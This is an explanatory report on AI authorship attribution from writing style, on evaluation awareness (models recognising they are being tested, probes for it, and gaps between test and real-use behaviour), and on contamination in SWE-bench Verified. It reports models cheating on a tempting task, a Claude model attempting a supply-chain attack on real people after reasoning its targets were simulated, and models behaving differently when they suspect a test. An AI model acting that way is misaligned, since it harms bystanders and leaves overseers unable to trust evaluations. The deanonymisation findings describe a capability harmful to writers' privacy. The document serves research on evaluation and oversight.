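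Naming someone from a profile is inference rather than recall, as this report uses the terms. The training data tied Piper's name to her articles, but a review of a wartime comedy is not a near copy of any of them, so the model has to combine the cues in the review with a remembered premise, roughly "Piper writes like this". This inference is more limited than the one about beaches. The model can use botany and geology to identify a coast whose photographs it has never seen, but general knowledge cannot give it the name of a person it has never come across.

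So we should expect failures with obscure writers on either account, and these failures are not evidence that the successes came from stored passages. Piper tried passages by friends who publish little under their real names, and Claude could not name them. Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, describes pasting in a whole published blog post, accidentally including the blog's title, and still going unrecognised.

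The blogger Jeff Kaufman found something similar within his own writing. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (jefftk, 2026), he gave three models two passages from unpublished blog posts and an email about which way the fans should blow at a dance. All three models named him every time. None named him from any of four drafts of college application essays he wrote in 2003, although these were longer. If his style had changed since 2003, a profile built from his adult blogging would fail in this way. This result makes Piper's success with her own college essay more puzzling, and her success may have depended more on the debating.

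### Account details and web searches

A chat service can give a model more information than the user types. A commenter under *Claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked Claude in incognito mode to list what was in its context and found a line placing the user in Bengaluru. Custom instructions carry over into incognito mode too. One reader who tried to repeat Piper's test kept getting Scott Alexander and Matthew Yglesias as answers, then noticed that most of Claude's guesses came from a list of favourite writers in the account's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

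In an early run of the study by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text*, the programming tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. After that, the researchers sent nearly all their queries through an API, a channel for programmers that passes the model little beyond what the user supplies. Piper had also used the API, as well as incognito mode and a friend's computer, and got her own name in all three. The API result makes account information an unlikely explanation.

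Web search would be a third explanation, besides recall and inference. A model with a search tool needs no stored profile, because it can look for someone who fits. Keeping the passage offline does little to rule this out, since the model would search for the person, not the passage. Piper told Claude not to search, but the instruction alone could not guarantee that it complied. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, switched web search off, and Claude still named him.

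Stevens calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities, and the text was two new paragraphs on Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had written almost nothing about in public. On the first day, Claude named him at least 90% of the time. The next day, under what he believed were the same conditions, it named him about 15% of the time. He noted that the service's hidden instructions would have differed, because they include the date. Even 15% is far above chance for picking one name from everyone who writes online, but the drop is a good reason to distrust any single screenshot.

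### Would Claude have said Piper anyway?

The wrong names in Piper's table all belong to established writers. A model that guesses such writers when it is uncertain will sometimes be right, most visibly for the well-known writers who run these tests and report the results. A reader of Piper's article suggested a more specific bias, toward Piper herself. She is known for asking models to guess authors, so the request to guess might itself make a model more likely to name her, apart from any evidence in the prose.

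To find out, someone would have to give Claude many passages by other people, preferably essayists with similar interests, and count how often it names Piper. Neither Piper nor McArdle reports such a count. The count matters because even a low false-alarm rate can produce enough wrong attributions to outnumber the correct ones. If Piper wrote five of 1,000 unsigned essays, and Claude named her for those five and for 2% of the rest, only about a fifth of its attributions to her would be right, even though a test using only her essays would show no errors.

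The evidence is fragmentary. Claude did not name Piper for everyone who asked, since McArdle, Kaufman and Stevens each got their own names. But it wrongly named her at least once. When she tested a close friend's messages from a private chat channel, with permission, Claude guessed two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. Further passages brought up other mutual friends. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up turns of phrase from their circle. If she is right, these wrong guesses are near misses, the kind of error to expect from a model combining cues.

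Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on LessWrong, had a similar experience. Opus 4.7 named him as the author of his unposted fiction, although a language model had written about 40% of it. He was also its first guess for several of his articles, but its other guesses were always people from the same community, some with quite different styles. Then another Finnish member reported that Claude kept attributing his writing to Sotala. The model may have inferred that the writer was Finnish and from this community, then named the best-known person who fit. That would still be fairly clever inference, but it would identify a small group rather than an individual. Stevens objected that the same reasoning would not lead to him, because "British" and "from this community" should suggest several other people first.

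Other attempts in the same discussion failed. One person reported four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended more on subject matter than on style. Another said that if a thousand people try this every week and ten succeed, the ten will announce the end of anonymity and the rest will think little of it. They wanted a success rate from at least dozens of writers.

### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

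Seven months later, Desai and colleagues tested whether models could name the writers of anonymous peer reviews, which academic conferences use to assess submitted papers. One member of the team had been a programme chair of ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. He ran the models on 15,136 of its reviews, written by 3,342 people. The reviews had never been public, and their writers had never been named. Each model received one review at a time, with no tools and no list of candidates.

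Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the texts. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, was right for 5%.

The model's correct guesses cannot come from stored copies of the reviews, because there were no copies to store. A habit of naming famous researchers cannot explain them either. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of these reviews, so a model that kept naming the same few famous researchers would almost always be wrong.

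The researchers also collected journal reviews, papers on language processing, short stories and Reddit comments, all published after Opus 5.5's release. Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after they finished collecting, so its release date alone can't rule out that it saw these texts in training, which makes its results slightly weaker evidence of inference than those of Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 named an author of 43% of the papers that a detector did not label as AI-written, and the username behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

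Fable 5.2 named the right writer for 27% of these public texts, and its stated confidence was a fairly good guide to which answers were correct. It reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek. This error rate is the closest available measure of the false-alarm rate missing from Piper's tests. But it is an average over all names, and the rate for one prominent name among writers of her own circle could be much higher.

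Success depended heavily on how much of the writer's work the model had likely read. Desai and colleagues estimated this from a user's activity on Reddit, the number of ratings an author had on the book site Goodreads, and asking the model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3.

| Writers | Texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with no posts in that forum over the previous year | 2% |
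| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction authors with no Goodreads profile | 4% |
| Fiction authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction authors with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |
| ICML reviewers it rated 0 for familiarity | 0% |
| ICML reviewers it rated 3 for familiarity | 76% |

A stored profile would produce this slope, but so would a habit of guessing well-known people. The short stories help distinguish the two explanations. The 206 stories had 187 authors, little more than one story each, so to get all the popular authors right the model had to choose the correct popular author each time, which a preference for famous people would not be enough to achieve.

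Another experiment tested for the profiles directly. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and the name of a forum, asked it to write two comments in that person's style, and then had Opus 5.5 guess who had written them. It named the imitated user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor had recognised. So the model has stored something about these people that does not depend on any particular text, although an imitation could succeed by reproducing a user's favourite subjects rather than their style.

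Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so recognising Piper from 125 words is exceptional, as one might expect for a writer with such a large public record. The day-to-day collapse that Stevens saw did not recur on the Reddit comments, where Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1% over five runs. For the 39 users most familiar to it, it named the right writer in all five runs for 93% of comments.

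### Subject matter and style

The content of a review can reveal who wrote it, because reviewers often ask authors to cite the reviewer's own papers. Such self-citations appeared in 106 of the 1,559 public journal reviews, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and for 17% of the rest. This is an old weakness of anonymous review. Desai and colleagues cite work from 2003 that identified 40% to 45% of authors from their citations alone.

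Sometimes the model has to rely more on the content of the text. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of one review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. It explained that the reviewer self-described as a wellbeing researcher, took a specialist position on whether economic growth makes people happier, and combined British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. If the model did reach the name this way, this is a very clear case of inference from few clues, because the subject left only a few specialists and the language ruled out most of them.

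To estimate how much the topic alone reveals about who wrote a paper, the researchers tested Opus 5.5 on 34 papers that appeared after its training cutoff and that a detector judged to be human-written. Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. With only the keywords or the title and abstract, it was asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, rather than who wrote the paper.

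The researchers conclude that the full text is necessary. That seems right for about the last third of the successes, but those may not have come from style. A full paper contains much more about its subject than an abstract does, and the researchers left in the in-text citations, including the authors' citations of their own work. The gap between 53% and 76% is also only eight of the 34 papers.

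Rewording a text is a better way to separate style from content, because it should change only the style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to disguise the author while keeping the meaning, then tested Opus 5.5 and Argon again on the rewritten versions. On 398 private reviews contributed by six researchers, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15%. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 fell from 17% to 10%. The drops were smaller on papers, where Opus 5.5 fell from 35% to 31%, and on stories, where Argon fell from 19% to 16%.

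How much identification depends on wording varies by type of text. Most of the successes on private reviews depended on it, while a paper's content apparently identifies its authors almost as well in someone else's words. The result for stories is more surprising because people associate fiction with style, but plots, settings and preoccupations survive a rewrite. Some habits that a reader would call style, such as the order in which a writer tells things, probably survive too, so the rewriting gives an upper limit on what content contributes by itself.

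The models' explanations cannot establish how they identified a writer. Piper found Claude's explanations often absurd. For instance, Claude argued that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement she is associated with, famously love the film she had reviewed, but she doubts that they do. She suspects that the model responds to small habits of prose and then invents the reasoning it gives. Desai and colleagues had Argon use Google Search to check factual claims from four models' explanations of the ICML reviews. Argon found outside support for 96% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. This suggests that the claims were mostly accurate, but it doesn't show what led the models to the names.

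### Novels with the words shuffled

Models may have memorized passages from published books, so researchers have to separate memory of the text from recognition of its style. Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, did this with 81 English-language novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. They cut the novels into sentences of 20 to 50 words and gave several small models extra training in matching sentences to authors. They kept one novel by each author out of this training.

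All the models did better on new sentences from novels they had been trained on than on sentences from other novels. Part of what they learned was therefore a shortcut, specific to the book and not the author. On the withheld novels, the two best models were still right roughly 24% of the time, about six and a half times as often as chance, so a single sentence does carry some trace of its author.

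These two models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, seem to have identified authors in different ways. Hicke and Mimno asked the versions without the extra training who had written each sentence. Llama named the right author for 33% of the sentences, and did better with authors who have longer Wikipedia pages. Flan-T5 was right for only one sentence. The researchers infer that Llama had memorised many of the books, whereas Flan-T5 learned the authors' styles during the extra training.

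The change in Llama's accuracy after that training supports them. It fell from 88% to 44% on Dickens and rose from 1% to 62% on Marie Corelli, a much less famous novelist. The model seems to have lost some stored text and gained some knowledge of style.

Hicke and Mimno treat a correct answer from the untrained model as a sign that it memorised the book, because they think it unlikely that the model already had a profile of each author's style. That assumption is reasonable for a small model and a single sentence, but it would not be for the models that Desai and colleagues tested, which routinely identify who wrote texts they cannot have stored. A correct answer from Fable 5.2 to the same question would therefore be weak evidence that it had memorised the novel.

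They then altered the sentences from the withheld novels by removing capitals or punctuation, replacing names or common words with a placeholder, or shuffling the words. Masking the names of characters and places lowered accuracy by an average of only about 9% for Llama and 4% for Flan-T5, which suggests that the models weren't relying heavily on those names. Accuracy fell most when common words were masked or the words were shuffled. With the words in random order, Flan-T5 did worse than a simple statistical method that ignores word order.

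Flan-T5 showed almost no sign of having memorised the books, so its worse performance on shuffled text suggests that it recognised authors largely by how they arrange words. The result for Llama is ambiguous, because shuffling a sentence also makes it harder to match with a stored copy. The researchers make a similar point about masking.

When their models misattributed a sentence, they usually named one of two or three authors. George Gissing, one of the less famous novelists in the set, was among the two most frequent wrong answers for every language model tested. A model's default guess is therefore not always a famous author, and identifying it requires counting the wrong answers. Nobody has reported that count for Piper.

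### When the model may search

The idea that a model might infer private facts instead of remembering them predates all of these cases. It appears in the title of a 2023 paper by Staab and colleagues, *Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy Via Inference with Large Language Models*, which the essayist Gwern includes in a list of writings on the subject, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*. Much of the work since then has given models outside help. According to Desai and colleagues, Lermen and colleagues (2026) supplied web search and pools of candidates to match users across platforms.

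Success under those conditions is evidence about a different ability, and we can infer little from it about what the model had stored. With a pool of candidates, the model only has to find the best match among people it has been shown, and a random guess is more likely to be right when the pool is smaller. With web search, it can read about a person it never encountered in training. This distinction may not comfort the people concerned. Someone like Mills is safe from a model working alone because it has no profile to compare the writing with, but a search engine could supply one.

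## Telling a test from real use

A model can sometimes infer why someone sent a message, as well as who wrote it. Developers test models with exam questions, staged dilemmas and invented office work, and a model will sometimes write that the situation looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that someone is testing it rather than using it for real. It worries developers because if a model behaves differently in tests, the results are a poor guide to what it will do for its users.

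Some evidence for this ability comes from asking models directly. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with software tools, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996.

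Sceptics think the models recognise exam formatting. A question with four lettered options looks like an exam whoever sends it, and few people write to a chatbot that way. A model could do well on a collection like this by answering "test" whenever it saw such a layout, without any idea of the sender's purpose. Some models also named the benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that an item came from, but they may have recalled it, since many benchmarks are in the training data.

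### What a probe picks up

Researchers use probes to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate test prompts from real ones and found that the probes also worked on datasets outside their training data.

To build such a probe, a researcher collects prompts of both kinds and runs them through the model. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers. The researcher picks a layer and saves the list for the last token, because by then the model has read the whole prompt. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the prompt is a test. This probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)), where *a* is the list, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Training adjusts *w* and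 *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and leaves the model unchanged.

High accuracy on new prompts shows that some weighted sum of the model's internal numbers differs between test prompts and real ones, but not what the difference is about. If every test prompt were in French and every real one in English, the probe could be right every time by detecting French. It could equally rely on lettered answer options if only the test prompts had them, and a model has to represent those somehow to answer the question. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

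### Exam questions that nobody set

Tests mostly look like tests and real requests mostly don't, so ordinary data cannot separate purpose from format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) therefore used all four combinations of purpose and format in an experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tests in exam format were questions from three standard benchmarks, and the real requests in conversational format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For real requests in exam format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in conversational format were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark.

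She trained one probe in the standard way, using only the benchmark questions and the ordinary ShareGPT messages. She trained a second on all four groups, so that format no longer correlated with the label. The last two columns show the share of prompts each probe labelled "evaluation".

| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Exam | 98.8% | 98.5% |
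| First lines from MuTual | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Real use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as exam questions | Real use | Exam | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe responded to format, not purpose, in all four groups. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two groups used for training, so the probe couldn't have learned to separate long prompts from short ones. Formal tone didn't explain the result either, because the probe labelled almost none of the real messages "evaluation" when they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the exam layout. When real requests were rewritten in exam format, the probe initially called between 55% and 70% of them tests. The rewriting model had accidentally filled in some answers, and once Devbunova removed these, the share rose to about 94%.

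This is good evidence that a probe trained in the usual way can score almost perfectly by detecting exam layout. Devbunova used a single small model, and she concludes only that such probes cannot isolate a representation of being tested, not that models lack one.

### What the retrained probe learned

Devbunova argues that once format no longer correlates with the label, the probe learns the underlying concept of being tested. The numbers in the last column seem to support this, but a probe could also get all four groups right by learning what ShareGPT messages are like, since both groups of real requests come from ShareGPT and neither group of tests does. People write to ChatGPT about their code, essays and businesses, and changing the layout doesn't change those subjects. DeepSeek-V3 may also have left traces of its own style in the rewritten questions. Devbunova set aside a fifth of the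 data to check the probe, but that fifth came from the same sources, so a probe that had only learned to recognise the sources would have passed.

The MuTual result strengthens this suspicion. MuTual tests whether a model can continue a dialogue sensibly, but Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, which she describes as an approximation. A single line of small talk does not look like a test, so the standard probe's 0% was hardly a mistake. The retrained probe's 100% is harder to trust. If nothing in the line shows its purpose, the probe must have used something else, perhaps the scripted tone or the length, since these lines were shorter than the other prompts.

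Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 test prompts from two sources they had not seen, AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist mainly of harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". This was the retrained probe's only trial on new sources, and if it had learned to recognize purpose in general, it should have labelled at least a few correctly, although real users make harmful requests too and the wording may not reveal who is asking. Nguyen and colleagues had found that their own probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks as tests, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on the training examples.

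A fairer trial would use several sources for each of the four groups, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. The retrained probe might do well in that trial, but this experiment gives very little evidence for it. The experiment does give strong evidence against the standard probe.

### The reasons models give

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning step by step. A larger model then sorted the explanations into four categories, and agreed with human labels 93% of the time. The categories were formatting, such as multiple-choice options; artificial-looking inputs, such as mock websites or oversimplified names in code; naming a known benchmark; and reasoning about what the prompt was for.

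In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), formatting and artificial inputs made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the models near 12 billion parameters, these two reasons made up about 60%, while known benchmarks and reasoning about purpose made up about 35%.

Singh and Chaudhary conclude that small models match patterns, while larger ones begin to understand the context, but their categories do not quite support this. An artificial input such as a mock website can be a good reason to suspect a test, because someone must have made it up, so the 90% is not all pattern matching. The 35% combines recall, such as recognising a school mathematics problem from the benchmark GSM8K, with inference, such as considering why anyone would want the answer.

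One of the two datasets also contrasted GSM8K questions with ordinary chats. Format distinguishes these very well, so the models needed little else to tell them apart.

They made a second measurement that doesn't depend on what the models write. For two Phi-3 models, they estimated how much each token of the prompt pushed the model towards answering "evaluation". The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the push in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This fits the idea that the larger model takes in more of the prompt. However, they had generated all 300 prompts to contain formatting and artificial-looking inputs, so the results don't show how either model treats prompts without these features.

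### Internal signals and stated awareness

If a probe's signal and a model's remarks were two signs of the same recognition, they should tend to occur together. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of sentences similar to "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal numbers for the evaluator sentence from those for the user sentence. The average difference gave a direction running from "evaluator" to "user", and a prompt's score is its position along that direction.

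The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Chance level is 0.5, and at the best layer the probe scored above 0.7 for every model. At several other layers it scored below chance, especially in the Olmo models. The problem of separate sources arises here too, because the test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark on honesty, while the real ones came from a collection of chats.

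The researchers then sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate how much each answer showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and in four of the six models its highest value was lower than the highest value for a random direction.

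So the probe's reading barely predicts which prompts will lead a model to mention a test. The models mentioned tests so rarely that there was little to predict. In one model, only 5 of 3,000 answers scored above 0. All 1,000 prompts were also tests, so the correlation covers differences among tests, not between tests and real use. The result therefore doesn't show that models know about tests and keep quiet, but it does mean that a probe reading can't stand in for stated awareness, or the reverse.

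Heidari and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt were already separable in the base versions of the Olmo models, which had learned only to continue text and had not yet been trained as assistants. The probe may therefore be detecting a difference between kinds of writing, which any good model of text would represent, rather than how the model represents its own situation.

### The same models in tests and at work

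The most capable models comment on tests far more often than these small ones. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in tests and in real use at OpenAI. The test checked whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a task. For comparison, Hsu and Arnesen found similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

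Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the models' written reasoning included a suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) points out that these figures cover only suspicion that the models put into text. The match between tests and real cases was also approximate.

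These models evidently respond to something that differs between the two settings. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), OpenAI lists some plausible candidates: inconsistent tool replies, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Exam layout is an unlikely explanation, since the agent was working through a long task in both settings.

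All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model that suspects a test to behave better. Hsu and Arnesen propose that the models often misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A model on the lookout for such an attack would presumably treat a genuine warning as a trick.

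Those two percentages alone could be misleading, because an easier scenario might help a model both guess the objective and do the right thing. So the researchers also told the agent what the test's objective was, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Correct and incorrect information shifted its success substantially in opposite directions. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

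That last result has at least two possible explanations. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that perhaps awareness of a test doesn't matter unless the model also has a view of its objective. But the models' outputs already expressed suspicion in most test runs, so the announcement may have given them little new information.

Other experiments did find an effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a single added line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a tempting task from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour", which revealed some of the test's objective as well as the fact that it was a test. The experiment was small and used only one task. Still, if Fable 5.2 had already recognised the test and understood what it measured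 in every run, the line should have changed nothing, so its recognition was probably incomplete.

In *WARP*, a study of agents that use a web browser, an explicit statement that this was an evaluation lowered the success rate of prompt-injection attacks by 10.9 percentage points on one benchmark. A neutral statement of the same length, used as a control, did not, so the drop depended on the statement's meaning and not just on the extra text.

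### How much one suspicion should count

If an agent remarks in its reasoning that the task looks like a test, a reader can estimate the odds that it is one. The reader can multiply the odds from before seeing the remark by the rate of such remarks in tests divided by their rate in real use. The published figures are ranges over six models and don't pair each model's test rate with its real-use rate. But the ratio for each model must lie between the lowest test rate divided by the highest real-use rate (57.0 / 23.5, or about 2.4) and the highest test rate divided by the lowest real-use rate (83.7 / 4.6, or about 18).

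| Share of tests among such runs | Chance of a test after the remark, ratio of 2.4 | Ratio of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 11% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |

If half the runs are tests, a single voiced suspicion is fairly good evidence that a run is a test. If only one in 20 is, the suspicion is still more likely to be wrong than right, even with the most favourable ratio. A run with no such remark is less likely to be a test, but if half of all runs are tests, the chance is still between 15% and 36%.

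The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which real runs one counts. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked more broadly for reasoning about any grading or oversight that the scenario does not mention. They confirmed cases in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates are hundreds of times lower than Hsu and Arnesen's.

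The two studies used different models and counting methods, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted only cases that a person had confirmed. But the choice of runs probably matters a lot too. Hsu and Arnesen chose real episodes that resembled their test, with a warning in the agent's way, and most traffic contains no such episodes. The higher rate is the better guide to an episode of that kind. Dividing a test rate from one study by a real-use rate from the other would give a meaningless ratio in the thousands.

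Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to tell from a model's reasoning whether it thought it was in a test. The model could switch between "evaluation" and "training" as though they were the same thing, or refer to unexplained "watchers".

### Ninety-six per cent of what?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before release, reports an even higher rate in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

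How much this shows depends on the false-alarm rate. If the model considered the same possibility in 48% of comparable real tasks, a remark about it would double the odds that the task was a test. At 4.6%, the lowest rate in OpenAI's study, it would multiply those odds by about 21. Considering that one might be in a test is also much weaker than concluding it, and a cautious reasoner could consider it nearly every time.

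The false-alarm rate may be high. All the models in the study by Needham and colleagues answered "test" too often, and the newer ones were no better in this respect. Hsu and Arnesen's real-use rates reached 23.5%. These results don't measure Mythos 5.2 itself, but they make it unsafe to assume that its missing false-alarm rate is low.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own measure, which gives 43% for Mythos 5.2. This figure is compatible with the institute's because it counts something narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Opus 5.5 reached that score in 36% of transcripts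 and Opus 5 in 32%. Because the audits are tests, the 43%, like the 96%, needs to be compared with a rate from real use.

A high false-alarm rate would have some benefit for a developer. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere will be about equally suspicious in tests and in real use, so its test results may be a reasonable guide to its behaviour. The results are harder to interpret if a model suspects a test in 96% of tests but almost never in real use.

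### Shortcut or clue

A model may notice an artifact, such as a tool that reports a file as missing and then opens it, and conclude that someone has staged the task. People detect tests in the same way. The purpose of a message is a fact about the sender, so a reader can infer it from the text only through the traces it leaves there. A sceptic can say that the model has only detected a flaw in the setup, but if relying on such a trace were a shortcut, then every recognition of a test would be a shortcut too.

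Contradictory replies from a tool are dependable evidence of a test, so relying on them is not a shortcut. In a simulated environment, a language model may be making up the replies, and it can lose track of what it said before. A real file system seldom contradicts itself. Exam layout is weaker evidence, because a student may paste in a homework question. The layout correctly indicates that somebody wrote an exam, but the student is using the model for real. Devbunova's probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and a person shown the same questions would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

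A model can draw a bad inference from a reliable clue. During an evaluation by the British institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model was right that it was in a test, but it did not follow that the people were invented. It is also unclear whether the model acted on this belief, because it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

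Experiments can partly settle whether a model is reasoning from an artifact or merely reacting to it. The obvious experiment is to remove the artifact. If the model then suspects a test less, the artifact was contributing to its suspicion. This doesn't show whether the model was reasoning, because suspicion should fall in either case. A model that was reasoning from the artifact would have lost some of its evidence. Other changes would distinguish the two explanations.

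| Change | A fixed reaction to the artifact | Inference from a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the artifact from a test | Suspicion falls | Suspicion falls, unless other clues remain |
| Put the artifact into a real task | Suspicion rises | Suspicion rises |
| Put it into a real task and explain it innocently | Suspicion stays high | Suspicion falls again |
| Replace it with an unfamiliar inconsistency | No suspicion | Suspicion |

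A user might note that all names in the file are placeholders, to protect customers. A model that understood why placeholder names suggest a test would then give them less weight as evidence of one. The explanation would have to be believable, since a tester could write the same note.

Some existing results resemble the last two changes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked. This is easier to explain if the models were responding to whether anyone would really ask for the task, and not just to crude surface details.

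Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions of a scenario in which the model learns that it is in an evaluation. In one, scoring above a threshold would block the model's release, and in the other, scoring below it would. During training, evaluation-related talk increased only in the version where a high score would block release. The two versions had nearly the same layout, so the difference must have come from what the rule meant. However, the model did not have to detect the test, so the result shows that it was sensitive to the test's content, not that it could recognise a test.

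OpenAI has come closest to removing the artifacts that reveal a test. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a new model continues real users' conversations from which OpenAI has removed identifying details. Although the purpose was still to test them, models suspected a test about as often as in live use, unlike in traditional tests. So something in the material of traditional tests makes models suspicious, and they have no separate sense of the tester's intentions. The artifacts return when the work involves tools, because a language model has to simulate the tools' replies and a capable model may notice where they don't fit.

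## Finding the faulty file from a bug report

A test can mislead its developers even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because its training data may have included the answers. The risk is greatest for tests made from public material. Examples include contaminated mathematics tests and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Scores on SWE-bench Verified soon became standard in announcements of new models.

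Each task comes from a real bug in an open-source project, where both the code and users' bug reports are public. The benchmark uses bugs that the project's programmers have already fixed. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. A program then runs two groups of tests on the result. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The other group passed already and should still pass, which catches a fix that breaks something else. For this grading, the benchmark reuses tests that the programmers wrote or changed when they made the original fix.

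The tasks come from only 12 projects, all written in Python. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half of the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier. Those older bugs and their fixes had therefore been online for years before developers trained the models that took the test.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

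In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the bug report, without the code, and asked for the path of one file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file that the historical fix had changed. The projects contain about 760 Python files on average, yet o3 named a correct file for 76% of the bugs.

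The experiment removes the evidence a model would need to infer the answer, so if the model still succeeds, it must have got the answer some other way. But this works only if the remaining evidence is too weak to infer the answer from, and bug reports can contain strong clues. One report describes a bug in which RidgeClassifierCV, part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, rejects a certain option. Its sample code imports linear_model from sklearn, and the faulty file is sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py. A programmer who had never opened scikit-learn, but knew how people usually arrange Python files, could guess most of that path.

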